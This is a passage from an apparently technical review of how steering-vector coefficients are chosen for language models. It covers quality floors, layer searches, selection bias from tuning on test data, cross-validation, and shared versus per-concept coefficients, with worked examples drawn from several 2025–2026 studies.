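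Some uses call for a particular amount of the behavior rather than as much as possible. Wei and colleagues needed a range of storm intensities, so from the settings that passed their coherence filter, they kept the eight whose storm scores were closest to evenly spaced targets. With a target of 50, method A would use a coefficient of 0.4.

The order of averaging also matters. Suppose half the answers show the concept but ignore the question, and the other half answer the question without the concept. If the researcher averages the two scores separately across answers and then takes the harmonic mean of the averages, the result is middling. If the researcher takes the harmonic mean for each answer first, every answer gets zero, which describes the setting better because no answer did both.

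### How AxBench chooses its factor

Wu and colleagues choose a separate factor for each method and concept, at each of the layers they steer. They proceed as follows:

1. They draw 10 instructions at random from Alpaca-Eval, a set of ordinary user requests, and split them into two groups of five.
2. They generate an answer of up to 128 tokens to each instruction at each of 14 steering factors.
3. The language model that gives the concept and instruct scores also rates fluency as 0, 1 or 2. The harmonic mean of the three ratings is the answer's overall score.
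4. They pick the factor with the highest overall score on the first five instructions and report its score on the other five, so that luck in the first group does not carry over into the reported result.

A rating of zero on any of the three scales makes the overall score zero, while ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. Each factor's average covers only five answers, so one lucky answer can decide which factor is picked. A single answer that goes from 0 to 2 raises the average by 0.4, which is more than twice the average score of 0.165 for sparse-autoencoder vectors.

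### A two-stage search with a floor

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tuned vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as rhyme, a formal tone or the use of emojis, in a Qwen and a Llama model with 7 and 8 billion parameters. A language model scored trait expression and coherence from 0 to 100. For each vector, the search had two stages:

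1. They tested the whole numbers from 1 to 5 at layers 16 and 20, using five randomly sampled questions. Among the settings with an average coherence of at least 75, they took the one with the highest average trait expression as the anchor.
2. At the anchor's layer, they tested coefficients from 0.5 below the anchor to 0.5 above it in steps of 0.1, and applied the same rule again.

They stopped at any point where a setting reached a trait score of 90 with a coherence of at least 75.

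Without an early stop, this search tests 20 different settings. Testing every step of 0.1 from 1 to 5 at both layers would take 82. The shorter search relies on the first stage finding the right layer and roughly the right coefficient. With five questions per setting, a lucky result can put the anchor at the wrong coefficient or layer, and the second stage never returns to the other layer. Stopping early reduces the number of settings further, but for easy traits the reported setting is then the first good one and not necessarily the best.

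Earlier work with the same coherence score generally used a floor of 50. Subbiah and colleagues raised it to 75 to exclude repetitive or incoherent text. But their floor applies to the average score, so four answers scoring 95 and one incoherent answer scoring 0 would pass with an average of 76.

Some of the vectors that Subbiah and colleagues tuned still produced incoherent text, more often in Qwen than in Llama. For those traits, either no setting passed the floor, or a setting passed on five questions but did worse when tested on more. Subbiah and colleagues point out that these results are a best case, because the tuning and the evaluation used the same tasks and judge.

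### How much the floor changes the result

Xenos and colleagues measured the effect of the floor while testing Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), a way to build vectors without the accidental differences that an ordinary difference of means picks up. CCS subtracts the average activation for all the concepts from the target concept's mean activation. It then keeps only the part of the result that lies along a few directions in which activations vary strongly for the target concept and little for the others. Two settings control how many directions it keeps and how heavily it penalizes variation in the other concepts.

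They compared CCS with six other steering methods on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The tasks covered AxBench concepts, truthful answers, five personality traits and seven emotions. For the traits and emotions, they took the highest expression score among the strengths where fluency and adherence to the prompt were both at least 85 out of 100. They chose the two internal settings of CCS by cross-validation on the evaluation prompts, but chose the strength simply by its score. In the main results, CCS beat every other steering method on all three models and all four kinds of task.

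The paper acknowledges that the floor of 85 is arbitrary, so the team repeated the selection with floors from 50 to 90. The table shows the average percentage gain over the unsteered models for personality traits. Linear-AcT fits a map that moves activations towards those of the target, and the PCA vectors follow the directions in which the target's activations vary most.

| Quality floor | CCS | Linear-AcT | PCA | CAA |
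|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37% | 26% | 28% | 24% |
| 70 | 34% | 25% | 26% | 22% |
| 75 | 33% | 24% | 23% | 22% |
| 80 | 29% | 24% | 22% | 20% |
| 85 | 29% | 24% | 20% | 18% |
| 90 | 17% | 25% | 14% | 18% |

Floors of 50 to 70 barely changed the gains and did not change the ranking of the methods. At 75, Linear-AcT overtook PCA. Between 85 and 90, CCS fell from first to third. A reader who saw only the results at 90 would conclude that Linear-AcT was the best method for personality traits.

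On emotions, CCS ranked first at every floor. Its lead over PCA was 28 percentage points at a floor of 50 and grew to 75 points at a floor of 90. Methods that hardly changed the text lost almost nothing as the floor rose, because their answers already passed. A stricter floor therefore affects strong methods most.

### Strict floors drop concepts from the average

Part of the reversal at 90 comes from missing data. On Gemma, Linear-AcT had no strength that met the floor for one of the five traits, so its Gemma average covers only the other four. CCS had a strength that met the floor for every trait on all three models.

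A stricter floor only removes candidates, so it can't raise the best score for any given trait. Yet in the table, Linear-AcT's average rose from 24% to 25% under the stricter floor, probably because some of the hardest cases dropped out of the average.

For example, suppose a method raises three traits by 30, 20 and 4 points, an average of 18. If a stricter floor excludes every setting for the third trait, the average of the remaining two is 25. Counting the third trait as a gain of 0 instead gives an average of 16.7 and keeps the same traits in every average. The gain is 0 because an operator who found no acceptable setting would leave the model unsteered.

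Xenos and colleagues used no floor in their main AxBench results. When they did apply floors, they kept only the concepts that passed each floor for every method and every model. All 50 concepts remained at a floor of 1.2 on the scale of 0 to 2, but only 32 remained at 1.5 and 11 at 1.6. No concepts remained at 1.7, which is equivalent to 85 out of 100.

This makes the methods comparable at any one floor, but results at different floors cover different concepts. PCA's gain rose from 96% at a floor of 1.4 to 119% at 1.5 because it had performed poorly on the 13 concepts that dropped out. CCS's lead over the next-best method shrank from 206 percentage points without a floor to 4 points at 1.6. The paper describes the order of the methods as unchanged throughout, but PCA passes Linear-AcT at 1.6 in its figures.

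How strict a quality floor is also depends on the judge. In one study, 23 human raters gave 77% of 296 answers the top fluency score, while a language model judge gave 59% of the same answers the middle score. A fluency floor of 1.7 would exclude far more text with the model's ratings than with the human ones. The unsteered model's score is a useful reference for choosing a floor. In method A's sweep, the unsteered quality is 95, so a floor of 85 allows a loss of 10 points, and a floor of 96 would exclude even the unsteered model.

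### Searching over layers as well

The best coefficient depends on the layer, so comparing layers at one fixed coefficient can rule out a good layer because that coefficient is too weak or too strong there. Searching over layers and coefficients together avoids this but multiplies the number of settings to test. Even with a fixed layer, AxBench needs 140 answers per method and concept, or 70,000 per method for 500 concepts. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, so testing nine coefficients at each layer means 720 settings for a single concept, and each setting needs several answers and a judge.

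In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), Robertson, Zhu and colleagues argue that many concepts look hard to steer only because researchers fixed the layer in advance or tested too few settings. They searched for the best layer and coefficient for 20 concepts in three models with 2, 27 and 70 billion parameters. Some concepts scored well across a broad range of settings, while for others a small change in the layer or coefficient sharply lowered the score.

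Robertson and colleagues used an optimizer called a Tree-structured Parzen Estimator instead of a full grid. It tries some settings, compares where the good and bad results lie, and picks the next setting from the regions where good results are relatively common. Each search had 50 trials, with nine possible coefficients from 0.5 to 4.5. They report that the optimizer found good settings more reliably than a regular grid with the same number of trials.

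They then reduced the number of layers to search. For each concept, they used 500 matched pairs of prompts, one encouraging the concept and one discouraging it. They recorded the activation at the end of each prompt and took the difference within each pair. If these differences point in similar directions at a given layer, a single steering vector has a better chance of working there. They ranked the layers by this agreement and searched only the top 15.

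The smaller search reached 95% of its best score after 8.2 trials on average, about 40% fewer than the 13.7 needed when searching all layers. The final score changed by only 0.16 points out of 100 on average. On the 70-billion-parameter model, which had the most layers to exclude, the smaller search needed 42.7% fewer trials, and the final score rose by 0.8 points.

The restriction clearly hurt 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept behind these averages, lowering the score by 10.8 points in the worst case. Most of these failures occurred where agreement measured at the end of the prompt was largely unrelated to agreement measured over the response. Researchers can check for this before the search and allow more layers when they find it.

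The 40% figure is also hard to interpret because each search counts as successful when it reaches 95% of its own best result. A search that excludes the best layer has a lower target and may reach it sooner, so the saving means little unless the change in final score is also known. A researcher doesn't know the best result until the search is over, so they can save trials only by deciding beforehand to run fewer.

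Even with fewer layers, the search took a long time for some concepts. Robertson and colleagues found that when a concept's direction changed from one question to another, the search tended to take longer (a correlation of 0.44) and reach a lower final score (−0.46). Both correlations are moderate, so a researcher can use them to help decide which concepts deserve more trials, but not to predict how many.

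*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes a way to choose the layer by estimating how accessible the concept is at each one. The method applies the model's output matrix to the activations at every layer. This takes one run of the model per prompt instead of one per layer, so on a 32-layer model it uses about 30 times less compute than testing every layer. On Gemma 2 2B, the chosen layer achieved at least 99.7% of the best layer's effect for four of five families of concepts. The effect is measured as a change in probability, which doesn't capture the quality of longer text, and the researcher still has to sweep the coefficient at the chosen layer.

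### Predicting the outcome from the first few tokens

Fan and colleagues reduce the computation needed for each trial instead of the number of trials. Before the model finishes its answer, their method, SteerBoost, predicts whether the coefficient will be too weak, successful or too strong. A successful answer must show the concept and still respond coherently to the prompt.

The steered model generates the first six tokens. The unsteered model then processes the same prompt and tokens, so any difference in activations comes from steering. SteerBoost measures these differences at several tokens and layers and passes them to a classifier made of many small decision trees. Six tokens are about 5% of a 128-token AxBench answer, although the unsteered pass adds some computation.

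For difference-of-means vectors, the classifier had a macro-F1 of about 0.80 on concepts from its training data and about 0.72 on new ones. Macro-F1 averages performance equally over the three outcomes and has a maximum of 1. Answers steered too strongly were the easiest to predict. Fan and colleagues report that using these predictions to search for a coefficient gave nearly optimal results and required a small fraction of the usual text generation.

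At this accuracy, the predictions are more useful for discarding coefficients than for choosing the final one, and a researcher would still generate and score full answers for the few that remain. The classifier also needs training data. Fan and colleagues generated and labeled 1.4 million complete steered answers, far more than an ordinary sweep for one concept requires. The approach can therefore save money for someone who tunes many concepts or already has a trained classifier, but not for someone who needs a single coefficient.

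## Does picking the coefficient on test data inflate the score?

Picking the coefficient on test data inflates the score because each score in a sweep depends partly on chance. Chance has usually raised the highest score, so reporting that score overstates how well the coefficient works. This inflation is called selection bias. Researchers usually guard against it by dividing the prompts into a tuning split, which they use to choose the coefficient, and a test split, which they use to measure the score they report.

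### How large the inflation can be

Suppose a researcher tests 14 equally good coefficients on five prompts each and scores every answer from 0 to 2. If single answers have a standard deviation of 0.6, the average for each coefficient has a standard error of 0.6/√5, or about 0.27. The 14 averages scatter around the same true mean, and the researcher reports the highest.

To find how far the highest lies above the mean, treat the averages as independent draws from a normal distribution and measure them in standard errors. If Φ(x) is the chance that one draw falls below x, the chance that all k draws do is Φ(x)ᵏ. The expected value of the largest draw is then

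eₖ = ∫ x · kΦ(x)ᵏ⁻¹φ(x) dx

where φ is the normal density. For 14 coefficients this comes to 1.70, so the expected inflation is 1.70 × 0.27, or 0.46. That is almost a quarter of the whole scale, although no coefficient is better than any other.

| Equally good coefficients | Expected maximum, in standard errors | Inflation with 5 prompts | With 20 prompts | With 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
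| 2 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 14 | 1.70 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.13 |

More prompts help a lot, while more coefficients do only moderate harm. Going from 14 to 50 raises the inflation by about a third.

Real scores are rarely normally distributed, but the problem can be just as large. If one answer in ten scores 2 and the rest score 0, the true mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is again 0.6. The best of 14 five-prompt averages would then be 0.73 on average, making a 10% success rate look like more than a third.

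### Why most sweeps inflate less

Most researchers use the same prompts at every coefficient. An easy prompt raises all 14 averages equally, so only the remaining noise inflates the maximum. If the scores at any two coefficients have a correlation of ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 would reduce it from 0.46 to 0.32.

Picking the best score also inflates it less when some coefficients are truly better than others, as in real sweeps. With two equally good coefficients and five prompts, reporting the higher score adds 0.15 on average. If one is truly better by 0.8, noise seldom changes which scores higher, and the inflation is less than 0.01. In a typical sweep, only a few coefficients near the peak are close enough for noise to decide which scores highest. If four were equally good, the inflation would be 0.28.

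Averaging over many concepts does not remove the bias if the researcher picks a coefficient for each concept. Each concept's score is then the highest of several noisy scores, so it tends to be too high. In the flat example with 500 concepts, the average would still be 0.46 too high, but its standard error would be below 0.01 because the standard error does not reflect this bias.

### A held-out score can be too low

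Scoring the chosen coefficient on a separate test split removes the inflation, but the researcher may still have chosen the worse coefficient. Suppose coefficient A has a true mean of 1.0 and coefficient B a true mean of 0.8, and the researcher compares them on five tuning prompts with independent noise. B scores higher about 30% of the time. The chosen coefficient's score on the tuning prompts averages 1.07, which is above even A's true mean. On new prompts it averages 0.94, which understates the 1.0 the vector achieves at the better coefficient.

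With 50 tuning prompts, B wins only 5% of the time and the test average rises to 0.99. An operator who plans to tune on five prompts should still expect 0.94. But 0.94 is not the limit of the vector, because the lower score comes from sometimes choosing a worse coefficient.

In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) studied both errors in ordinary machine-learning classifiers. They argued that a score used for selection needs low variance at least as much as it needs to be unbiased, because a noisy score leads researchers to choose settings that scored well by chance. The effects of this over-fitting were often as large as the performance differences between learning algorithms.

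### Locked coefficients in the sycophancy study

Kelkar and colleagues designed their sycophancy study with this problem in mind. They used 300 questions about philosophical positions, each of which states the user's opinion and offers two answers. Every question appears in both answer orders, because the unsteered Gemma model had a 93% bias towards option A. They split the questions evenly between tuning and test sets, and kept both orders of a question in the same set so that the tuning set wouldn't contain near-copies of test questions.

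Their behavior score is the log-probability of the answer that agrees with the user minus that of the other answer. For each vector, they chose the nonzero coefficient where this score differed most, in the expected direction, from the average for ten random vectors at the same coefficient. They repeated this with five random seeds, fixed the coefficient chosen most often, and evaluated it with three test seeds.

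Locking the coefficient chosen most often across seeds makes the result depend less on any one split, but it also lets some test questions influence the coefficient. No question is in both the tuning set and the test set of the same seed. But the locked coefficient comes from several seeds, and Kelkar and colleagues acknowledge that 12–15% of the test questions in each test seed (18 to 22 out of 150) also appear in another seed's tuning set. They did not measure the effect of this overlap. Cawley and Talbot criticized a similar shortcut, in which researchers tuned on the first five random splits of a dataset and used the median settings on all the splits. This shortcut made the classifiers look better than they were.

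The overlap probably matters little here. On Gemma, the vector for a skeptical persona lowered the sycophancy score by 0.711, with a standard deviation of 0.013 across the test seeds. If that spread reflects the noise in a score, choosing among eight equally good coefficients entirely on test data would add only about 0.02 to the measured effect. The devil's advocate vector on Qwen varied more between seeds, and the same calculation gives an increase of 0.28 against an effect of 2.27.

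The split does not cover the choice of which vectors to compare. On average, the vectors for three "critical" roles (skeptic, devil's advocate and judge) achieved 68% of the targeted CAA vector's reduction in sycophancy on Gemma and 98% on Qwen. But Kelkar and colleagues tested 11 vectors per model and left four out of the main comparison. Two of the four, the scientist and contrarian vectors, reduced sycophancy on both models but needed a positive coefficient on one and a negative coefficient on the other. They report all four in an appendix and concede that narrowing the list afterwards introduces its own selection effects.

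Using held-out questions also can't make up for a missing quality score. The selection rule ignored quality, which led to a coefficient of 500 for a pacifist vector on Qwen. At that strength, the model produced repetitive loops, and the team had to drop the result from the main comparison.

### Random vectors at the same coefficient

A change in behavior can hold up on test data that wasn't used to pick the coefficient and still have little to do with the concept, because any large enough push may alter a model's answers. Steering with random vectors at the same coefficient measures that general effect. Kelkar and colleagues compared their vectors with ten random vectors of equal length. The table shows the change in the sycophancy score, where more negative means less sycophancy.

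| Model and coefficient | Ten random vectors, mean ± standard deviation | Vectors under test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, +2000 | −0.15 ± 0.15 | −0.52 to −0.71 (three critical roles) |
| Gemma, −2000 | −0.22 ± 0.16 | −0.88 (CAA) |
| Qwen, +200 | −0.76 ± 0.91 | −1.70 to −2.27 (three critical roles) |
| Qwen, −200 | −1.10 ± 0.83 | −1.97 (CAA) |

The critical roles lie 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond the random average on Gemma, but only 1.0 to 1.7 beyond it on Qwen, where the random vectors' average reduction is more than half as large as CAA's. Some of the steering effect on Qwen may therefore come from disturbing the model in any direction. The effects of the critical roles and CAA were statistically significant on every test seed, but Kelkar and colleagues ran no significance tests against the random vectors.

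A random-vector control is informative only at the same strength as the vector it is compared with. In a separate check of factual answers on Qwen, the team used a random vector at +2000, ten times the coefficient of the critical roles, and Qwen gave repetitive non-answers to all 16 questions. As the paper notes, the strengths were not matched, so the result can't show that the role vectors preserve factual accuracy better than a random vector at the same strength.

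A stricter control would run the whole selection procedure on each random vector, choosing the coefficient that scores best for that vector on the tuning split. The average drop from tuning score to test score would then directly measure selection bias.

### Three other ways to choose

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) splits the instructions in half, as AxBench does, using five per concept to choose the factor and five to score it. With so few instructions for choosing the factor, the score may understate how well a good vector steers.

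Arad and colleagues' main finding is that sparse-autoencoder features steer better if they strongly raise the probability of their own associated tokens. Keeping only features above a threshold on this measure raised the average score at one layer of Gemma 2 9B from 0.293 to 0.546. The scores did not rise steadily across the four thresholds reported, which gave 0.325, 0.373, 0.338 and 0.546 from loosest to strictest. The steering factor was chosen on separate data but the threshold was not, so 0.546 is the best of four test scores. It is also the noisiest average, because the strictest threshold leaves the fewest features.

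Xenos and colleagues acknowledge that the strength in their CCS results is "not itself cross-validated". They cross-validated only the two internal settings, by a majority vote over three folds of the evaluation prompts. The vote makes the choice of those settings more stable, but every prompt can influence it, so a score on those prompts is not a held-out score. Under the assumptions of the worked example, choosing among 11 strengths with ten instructions per AxBench concept would inflate the score by up to 0.30. That is about as large as CCS's lead over the next-best steering method, so the ranking could depend on whether the inflation is the same for every method.

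For truthfulness, the paper lists the strength chosen separately for each of two folds. The CAA vectors got the same strength in both folds on all three models. CCS got 0.6 and 0.8 on Llama, 0.7 and 0.9 on Qwen, and 0.4 and 0.8 on Gemma. The CCS strengths could differ because the scores are noisy or because a range of strengths works equally well, and we can't tell which from the selected values alone.

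Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, set the strength by a rule and used the sweep as a check. They steered answers to climate questions towards one of four values, such as social justice, while trying not to raise the other three. Their score is how often a judge sees more of the target value in the steered answer than in the unsteered one, minus the average of this rate for the other values. Because the vectors for different values overlap, they also applied a correction to separate them.

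On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Pan and colleagues tested each of four coefficients with each of four versions of the correction, for 16 settings in all, using 20 questions and two of the values. With the full correction, the scores at coefficients of 15, 20, 25 and 30 were −0.4%, +12.5%, 0.0% and −7.9%. They warn that a swing of 10 points between neighboring coefficients is within the noise. Judging by the share of ties in their main experiment, the standard error is probably 6 or 7 points per setting, if the judgments are independent. If all 16 settings were equally good, the best score would then beat the average by about 11 points by luck.

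The paper nevertheless treats the best-scoring setting as confirmation that weakening the correction always hurts. In the same sweep, a weaker correction did better at coefficients of 25 (+6.7% versus 0.0%) and 30 (+7.5% versus −7.9%). Twenty questions are too few to confirm or refute the claim.

In the main experiment on 100 questions, the winning setting scored +6.0%, less than half its score in the sweep. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the main experiment covers all four values. On a 3-billion-parameter model, the team used a coefficient of 26, which had not won that model's sweep. It scored +10.4% on 20 questions and +14.0% on 200. Unlike a winning setting, which tends to score lower on new questions, a setting that wasn't picked for its score is as likely to score higher as lower.

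The main results probably contain little selection bias, because the team had set both coefficients so that the scaled steering vector was about 15% as long as the activation.

### Keeping the choice out of the score

The simplest remedy is a **fixed split**. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods on safety-related behaviors, chooses layers and coefficients on a validation (tuning) split. It searches every second layer between 25% and 80% of the model's depth and, for methods with a coefficient, the whole numbers from −3 to 3. A 32-layer model has about 60 such combinations, so the expected maximum score is 2.3 standard errors above the mean. The benchmark also discards most directions that shift next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions.

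A fixed split wastes prompts when there are few of them. **Nested cross-validation** lets a researcher use every prompt for both purposes at different times. With ten prompts, it could work as follows:

1. Set two prompts aside.
2. Choose a coefficient on the other eight.
3. Record the scores of the two prompts at that coefficient.
4. Repeat with a different pair until each prompt has been set aside once, then average the ten scores.

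If step 2 only compares coefficients, the average score over the eight prompts is enough. If the researcher also fits something to the prompts, such as the internal settings of CCS, step 2 needs its own round of cross-validation within those eight, which is why the method is called nested. Choosing only a coefficient takes almost no extra computation, because the sweep has already produced an answer to every prompt at every coefficient and the researcher only has to look up different entries in the table of scores.

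*GGSS* (2026), a study of steering to reduce social bias in models that handle images and text, includes a two-fold cross-validation of all the methods it compares. It puts four of the eight depicted identities in each fold, chooses a coefficient on one fold, measures the reduction in bias on the other, and then swaps the folds. For the paper's own method, six of the eight coefficients chosen across four models matched those in the main results, and steering reduced bias in every test fold.

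One mismatch was large. For a LLaVA model, the coefficient chosen was 1.0 on one fold and 0.25 on the other, yet the reductions on the opposite folds were 50.5% and 50.0%. The curve may be nearly flat between those values, in which case the choice is unstable but has little effect on the reduction. However, the folds contain different identities, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The coefficient can differ between folds, so a cross-validated score describes the tuning procedure, not any single coefficient. To get one coefficient for use, the researcher applies the same selection rule to all the prompts. The cross-validated score tends to slightly underestimate this coefficient's performance, because each fold's coefficient was chosen using fewer prompts.

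With **repeated splits**, the researcher randomly divides the prompts many times, chooses and tests a coefficient within each division, and averages the test scores. This makes the result depend less on which prompts land in the tuning split. Each test score has to use the coefficient chosen in its own division. Pooling the choices first, as Kelkar and colleagues did, lets test questions influence the coefficient. Because the divisions share prompts, their results aren't independent, and dividing the spread of a hundred test scores by √100 would give a standard error that is far too small.

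**The confidence interval should account for uncertainty in choosing the coefficient** if the claim is about a steering method rather than one fixed coefficient. An ordinary interval computed from the test prompts leaves this uncertainty out, but a bootstrap can include it. The researcher resamples the tuning prompts with replacement, picks a coefficient again, scores it on a resample of the test prompts, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the scores forms the interval. If the claim covers concepts in general, the researcher resamples the concepts as well. With only five tuning prompts the interval is rough, but it will at least be wide when changes in the chosen coefficient shift the score a lot.

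### Prompt types, datasets and judges

Checking the coefficient on new prompts of the same kind protects against luck with individual prompts, but doesn't establish whether the coefficient suits another type of prompt. Kelkar and colleagues tuned and tested on a choice between two answers. In one of their examples, steering made Gemma disagree with the user in free text, but its recorded choice stayed the same. The best coefficient for one format could therefore be wrong for the other.

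*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) chooses the steering strength on one dataset and tests it on two others that share no examples with the first. The study steers a model to obey its operator's instructions when a user's instructions conflict with them. The researchers wrote 30 such conflicts for tuning, including one where the operator requires at least ten words and the user wants at most three, and used two existing benchmarks for testing. The test data therefore can't influence the choice of strength, and good results also show that the chosen strength transfers to new data. But the tuning conflicts concern matters such as length, language and tone, while the tests include safety and tool use, so a poor test result might only mean that the tuning set led to the wrong strength.

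The judge can also bias the score. If a language model judge gives high marks to a quirk, such as repeated concept words, selection will favor coefficients that produce the quirk, and the same judge will reward it again on the test split. Using a second judge for the final score would reveal this. When Pan and colleagues had GPT-4o rejudge their answers, their best method scored 15.25%, compared with 15.42% from the original judge. The judges agreed only moderately on individual comparisons, so the close match holds only for averages.

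Absolute scores can shift much more when the instructions change as well. Arad and colleagues repeated AxBench's test of sparse-autoencoder features without their filter, using newly sampled instructions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge. They got 0.293 and 0.387 at two layers where AxBench had reported 0.191 and 0.140. They suggest that the sampled instructions or an unstable judge may have caused the difference. Either would make it risky to compare a new score with one from another paper.

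### Does the bias cancel when all methods share a grid?

Researchers who select on test data can argue that comparisons between methods are still fair, because selection inflates every score by a similar amount if all methods use the same coefficients and prompts. This is plausible for an experiment that Arad and colleagues ran outside AxBench. They chose each feature's factor and measured its effect on the same 50 prompts, then compared features that passed their filter with random sets of features of the same size. Both groups went through the same selection, so selection alone is unlikely to explain why only the filter helped.

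The argument fails when some methods have noisier scores than others. Suppose method A has a true mean of 1.0 at all 14 coefficients, and the scores of its answers have a standard deviation of 0.3. Method B has a true mean of 0.8 at every coefficient and a standard deviation of 0.9, because it alternates between excellent answers and failures. With five independent prompts per coefficient, picking the highest-scoring coefficient adds 0.23 to A's score and 0.69 to B's on average. The paper would then report about 1.23 for A and 1.49 for B, making the worse method look better. With 100 prompts per coefficient, the expected scores would be 1.05 for A and 0.95 for B, which ranks them correctly.

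Methods with flatter curves also gain more, because more of their coefficients have a chance of scoring highest. Methods with extra settings gain more too. The additive methods of Xenos and colleagues all share one grid of strengths. CAA has nothing else to tune, but CCS has two more settings, and the paper's AxBench tables list six values for one and more than a dozen for the other.

One comparison in the paper limits how much this could matter. On AxBench concepts with Gemma, fully tuned CCS scored 0.84, and the next-best steering method, PCA, scored 0.53. CCS still scored 0.70 when both of its internal settings were fixed at the same values for every concept, so more than half of its 0.31-point lead does not depend on tuning those settings for each concept. The remaining 0.14 could be a real benefit of that tuning or luck from searching more settings. Only scores on prompts not used to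 choose the settings could separate the two.

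## One coefficient for every concept, or one for each?

Tuning a separate coefficient for each concept shows what each steering vector can do at its best, while using a shared coefficient shows how well the vectors work without individual tuning. Separate coefficients are worth tuning only if concepts need different amounts of steering, and a sweep with few prompts per concept can make concepts appear to differ in this way when they don't.

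### Four levels at which to set the coefficient

A **global** coefficient is the same for every concept. A **per-concept** coefficient comes from a separate sweep for each concept, as in AxBench. An **input-dependent** coefficient changes from prompt to prompt or from token to token. A **learned** coefficient is a parameter trained together with the steering vector.

| Level | What a new concept needs, besides a vector | Extra work during generation |
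|---|---|---|
| Global | nothing | none |
| Per concept | tuning prompts and a judge to score the answers | none |
| Input-dependent | examples of text to steer and text to leave alone | a classifier runs on each prompt or token |
| Learned | example answers that show the concept, and a training run | none |

A global coefficient needs only one sweep, on tuning concepts that resemble the ones steered later. Tuning each concept separately takes 140 answers per concept in AxBench, so at that rate an operator who offers 10,000 concepts would have to generate and score 1.4 million answers.

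### The case for separate values

Concepts differ in how far the activations must move before the behavior appears. Suppose a formal tone appears at 0.2 of the activation's length and the text breaks down above 0.4, while references to dog training appear only at 0.6 and the text stays coherent up to 0.9. A shared coefficient of 0.5 would ruin the formal text and produce no references to dog training. Measuring the coefficient relative to the activation's length doesn't solve this, because these values are already measured that way.

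Separate values also let an operator switch steering off for concepts where it does harm. In the AxBench experiments of Xenos and colleagues, the best strength for Linear-AcT on Gemma was 0 for 12 of 50 concepts. Using 0 there is the right choice for an operator, but it makes the method look better in a comparison, because its average then includes unsteered answers for almost a quarter of the concepts.

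### The case for one value

A shared coefficient is a stricter test because a method does poorly on it if it works only in a narrow range of coefficients that differs between concepts. Suppose two methods both score 1.0 with per-concept tuning, but with one shared coefficient the first scores 0.95 and the second 0.40. Per-concept scores don't show this difference, which matters to anyone who wants to steer towards a new concept without sweeping coefficients first.

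Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Steering Vector* that the AxBench protocol's per-concept tuning "can mask sensitivity to the steering hyperparameter". They report all results for their method, flow-based activation steering (FLAS), at one fixed setting.

FLAS replaces the steering vector with a small neural network. The network reads a description of the concept and the current activation, and outputs a direction and speed of movement. FLAS then moves the activation in N steps:

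h ← h + (T/N) × v(h, t, c)

Here v is the network's output, c is the concept description and t is the elapsed time. The total flow time, T, serves as the coefficient. If v were the same vector at every step, the steps would add up to Tv, which is ordinary steering with a coefficient of T. In FLAS, v changes along the way, so the path can bend and differ between tokens.

Jin and colleagues trained the network on AxBench's set of about 16,000 concepts, drawing T at random between 0.5 and 2 so that the network would work at a range of strengths. They kept 500 concepts out of training and tested on 100 of those, with ten prompts per concept. All tests used three steps and T = 2. The table compares the network's scores, on a scale from 0 to 2, with those of prompting and HyperSteer, a much larger network that generates a steering vector from a description.

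| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| FLAS, T = 2 for every concept | 1.015 | 1.113 |
| Prompting | 0.762 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer | 0.608 | 0.934 |

The lead over prompting on the larger model is too small to treat as a real difference. Jin and colleagues estimate that a different draw of 100 concepts could move the smaller model's score by almost 0.04. They also had to draw their own unseen concepts because AxBench's list is unreleased, so the methods in the table were not all tested on the same concepts. The lead over HyperSteer is far larger than this uncertainty.

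Using one value for every concept also limits selection bias. The smaller model's score has a standard error of 0.024, so even picking the best of eight equally good flow times on the test concepts would raise the score by only about 0.03.

FLAS also tolerated a wide range of settings. On the smaller model, its concept score kept rising up to T = 4, twice the largest value used in training, and reached 1.33 there. Strong steering still reduced fluency, which was 0.85 out of 2 at that setting. On the larger model, difference-of-means vectors, Linear-AcT and a trained method called ReFT-r1 all collapsed at high strengths.

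Even at a fixed T, the network can learn to move activations further for one concept than for another, because it sees the concept description. Training on thousands of concepts may have taught it how strongly to steer for each one, which would otherwise require per-concept tuning. FLAS shows that a method can do well on new concepts without a sweep for each, but it is weak evidence that a single coefficient would suit ordinary steering vectors.

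### The strengths that one study chose

Xenos and colleagues expressed the strengths they selected for the 50 AxBench concepts as fractions of activation length, so differences in vector length can't explain why the strengths vary. The table shows how many concepts had each selected strength, for plain difference-of-means vectors (CAA) and for CCS.

| Model and method | 0 to 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.8 to 1.0 |
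|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, CAA | 20 | 4 | 16 | 10 |
| Llama, CCS | 1 | 5 | 37 | 7 |
| Qwen, CAA | 14 | 2 | 9 | 25 |
| Qwen, CCS | 4 | 3 | 32 | 11 |
| Gemma, CAA | 8 | 5 | 13 | 24 |
| Gemma, CCS | 1 | 1 | 31 | 17 |

On Llama, the CAA strengths include every value in the grid from 0.1 to 1.0, and 16 of the 50 are 0.1. The CCS strengths for the same concepts on Llama cluster around 0.6, which is also the most common CCS strength on the other two models. The strength that seems necessary for a concept therefore depends heavily on how the researchers built the vector.

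A real difference between the vectors could produce this pattern. The accidental differences that CCS is designed to remove may make up more of a CAA vector for some concepts than for others. When less of a vector's length represents the concept, the vector needs a larger coefficient to have the same effect. Removing the accidental part would then make the required coefficients more similar across concepts.

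### Real differences or noise?

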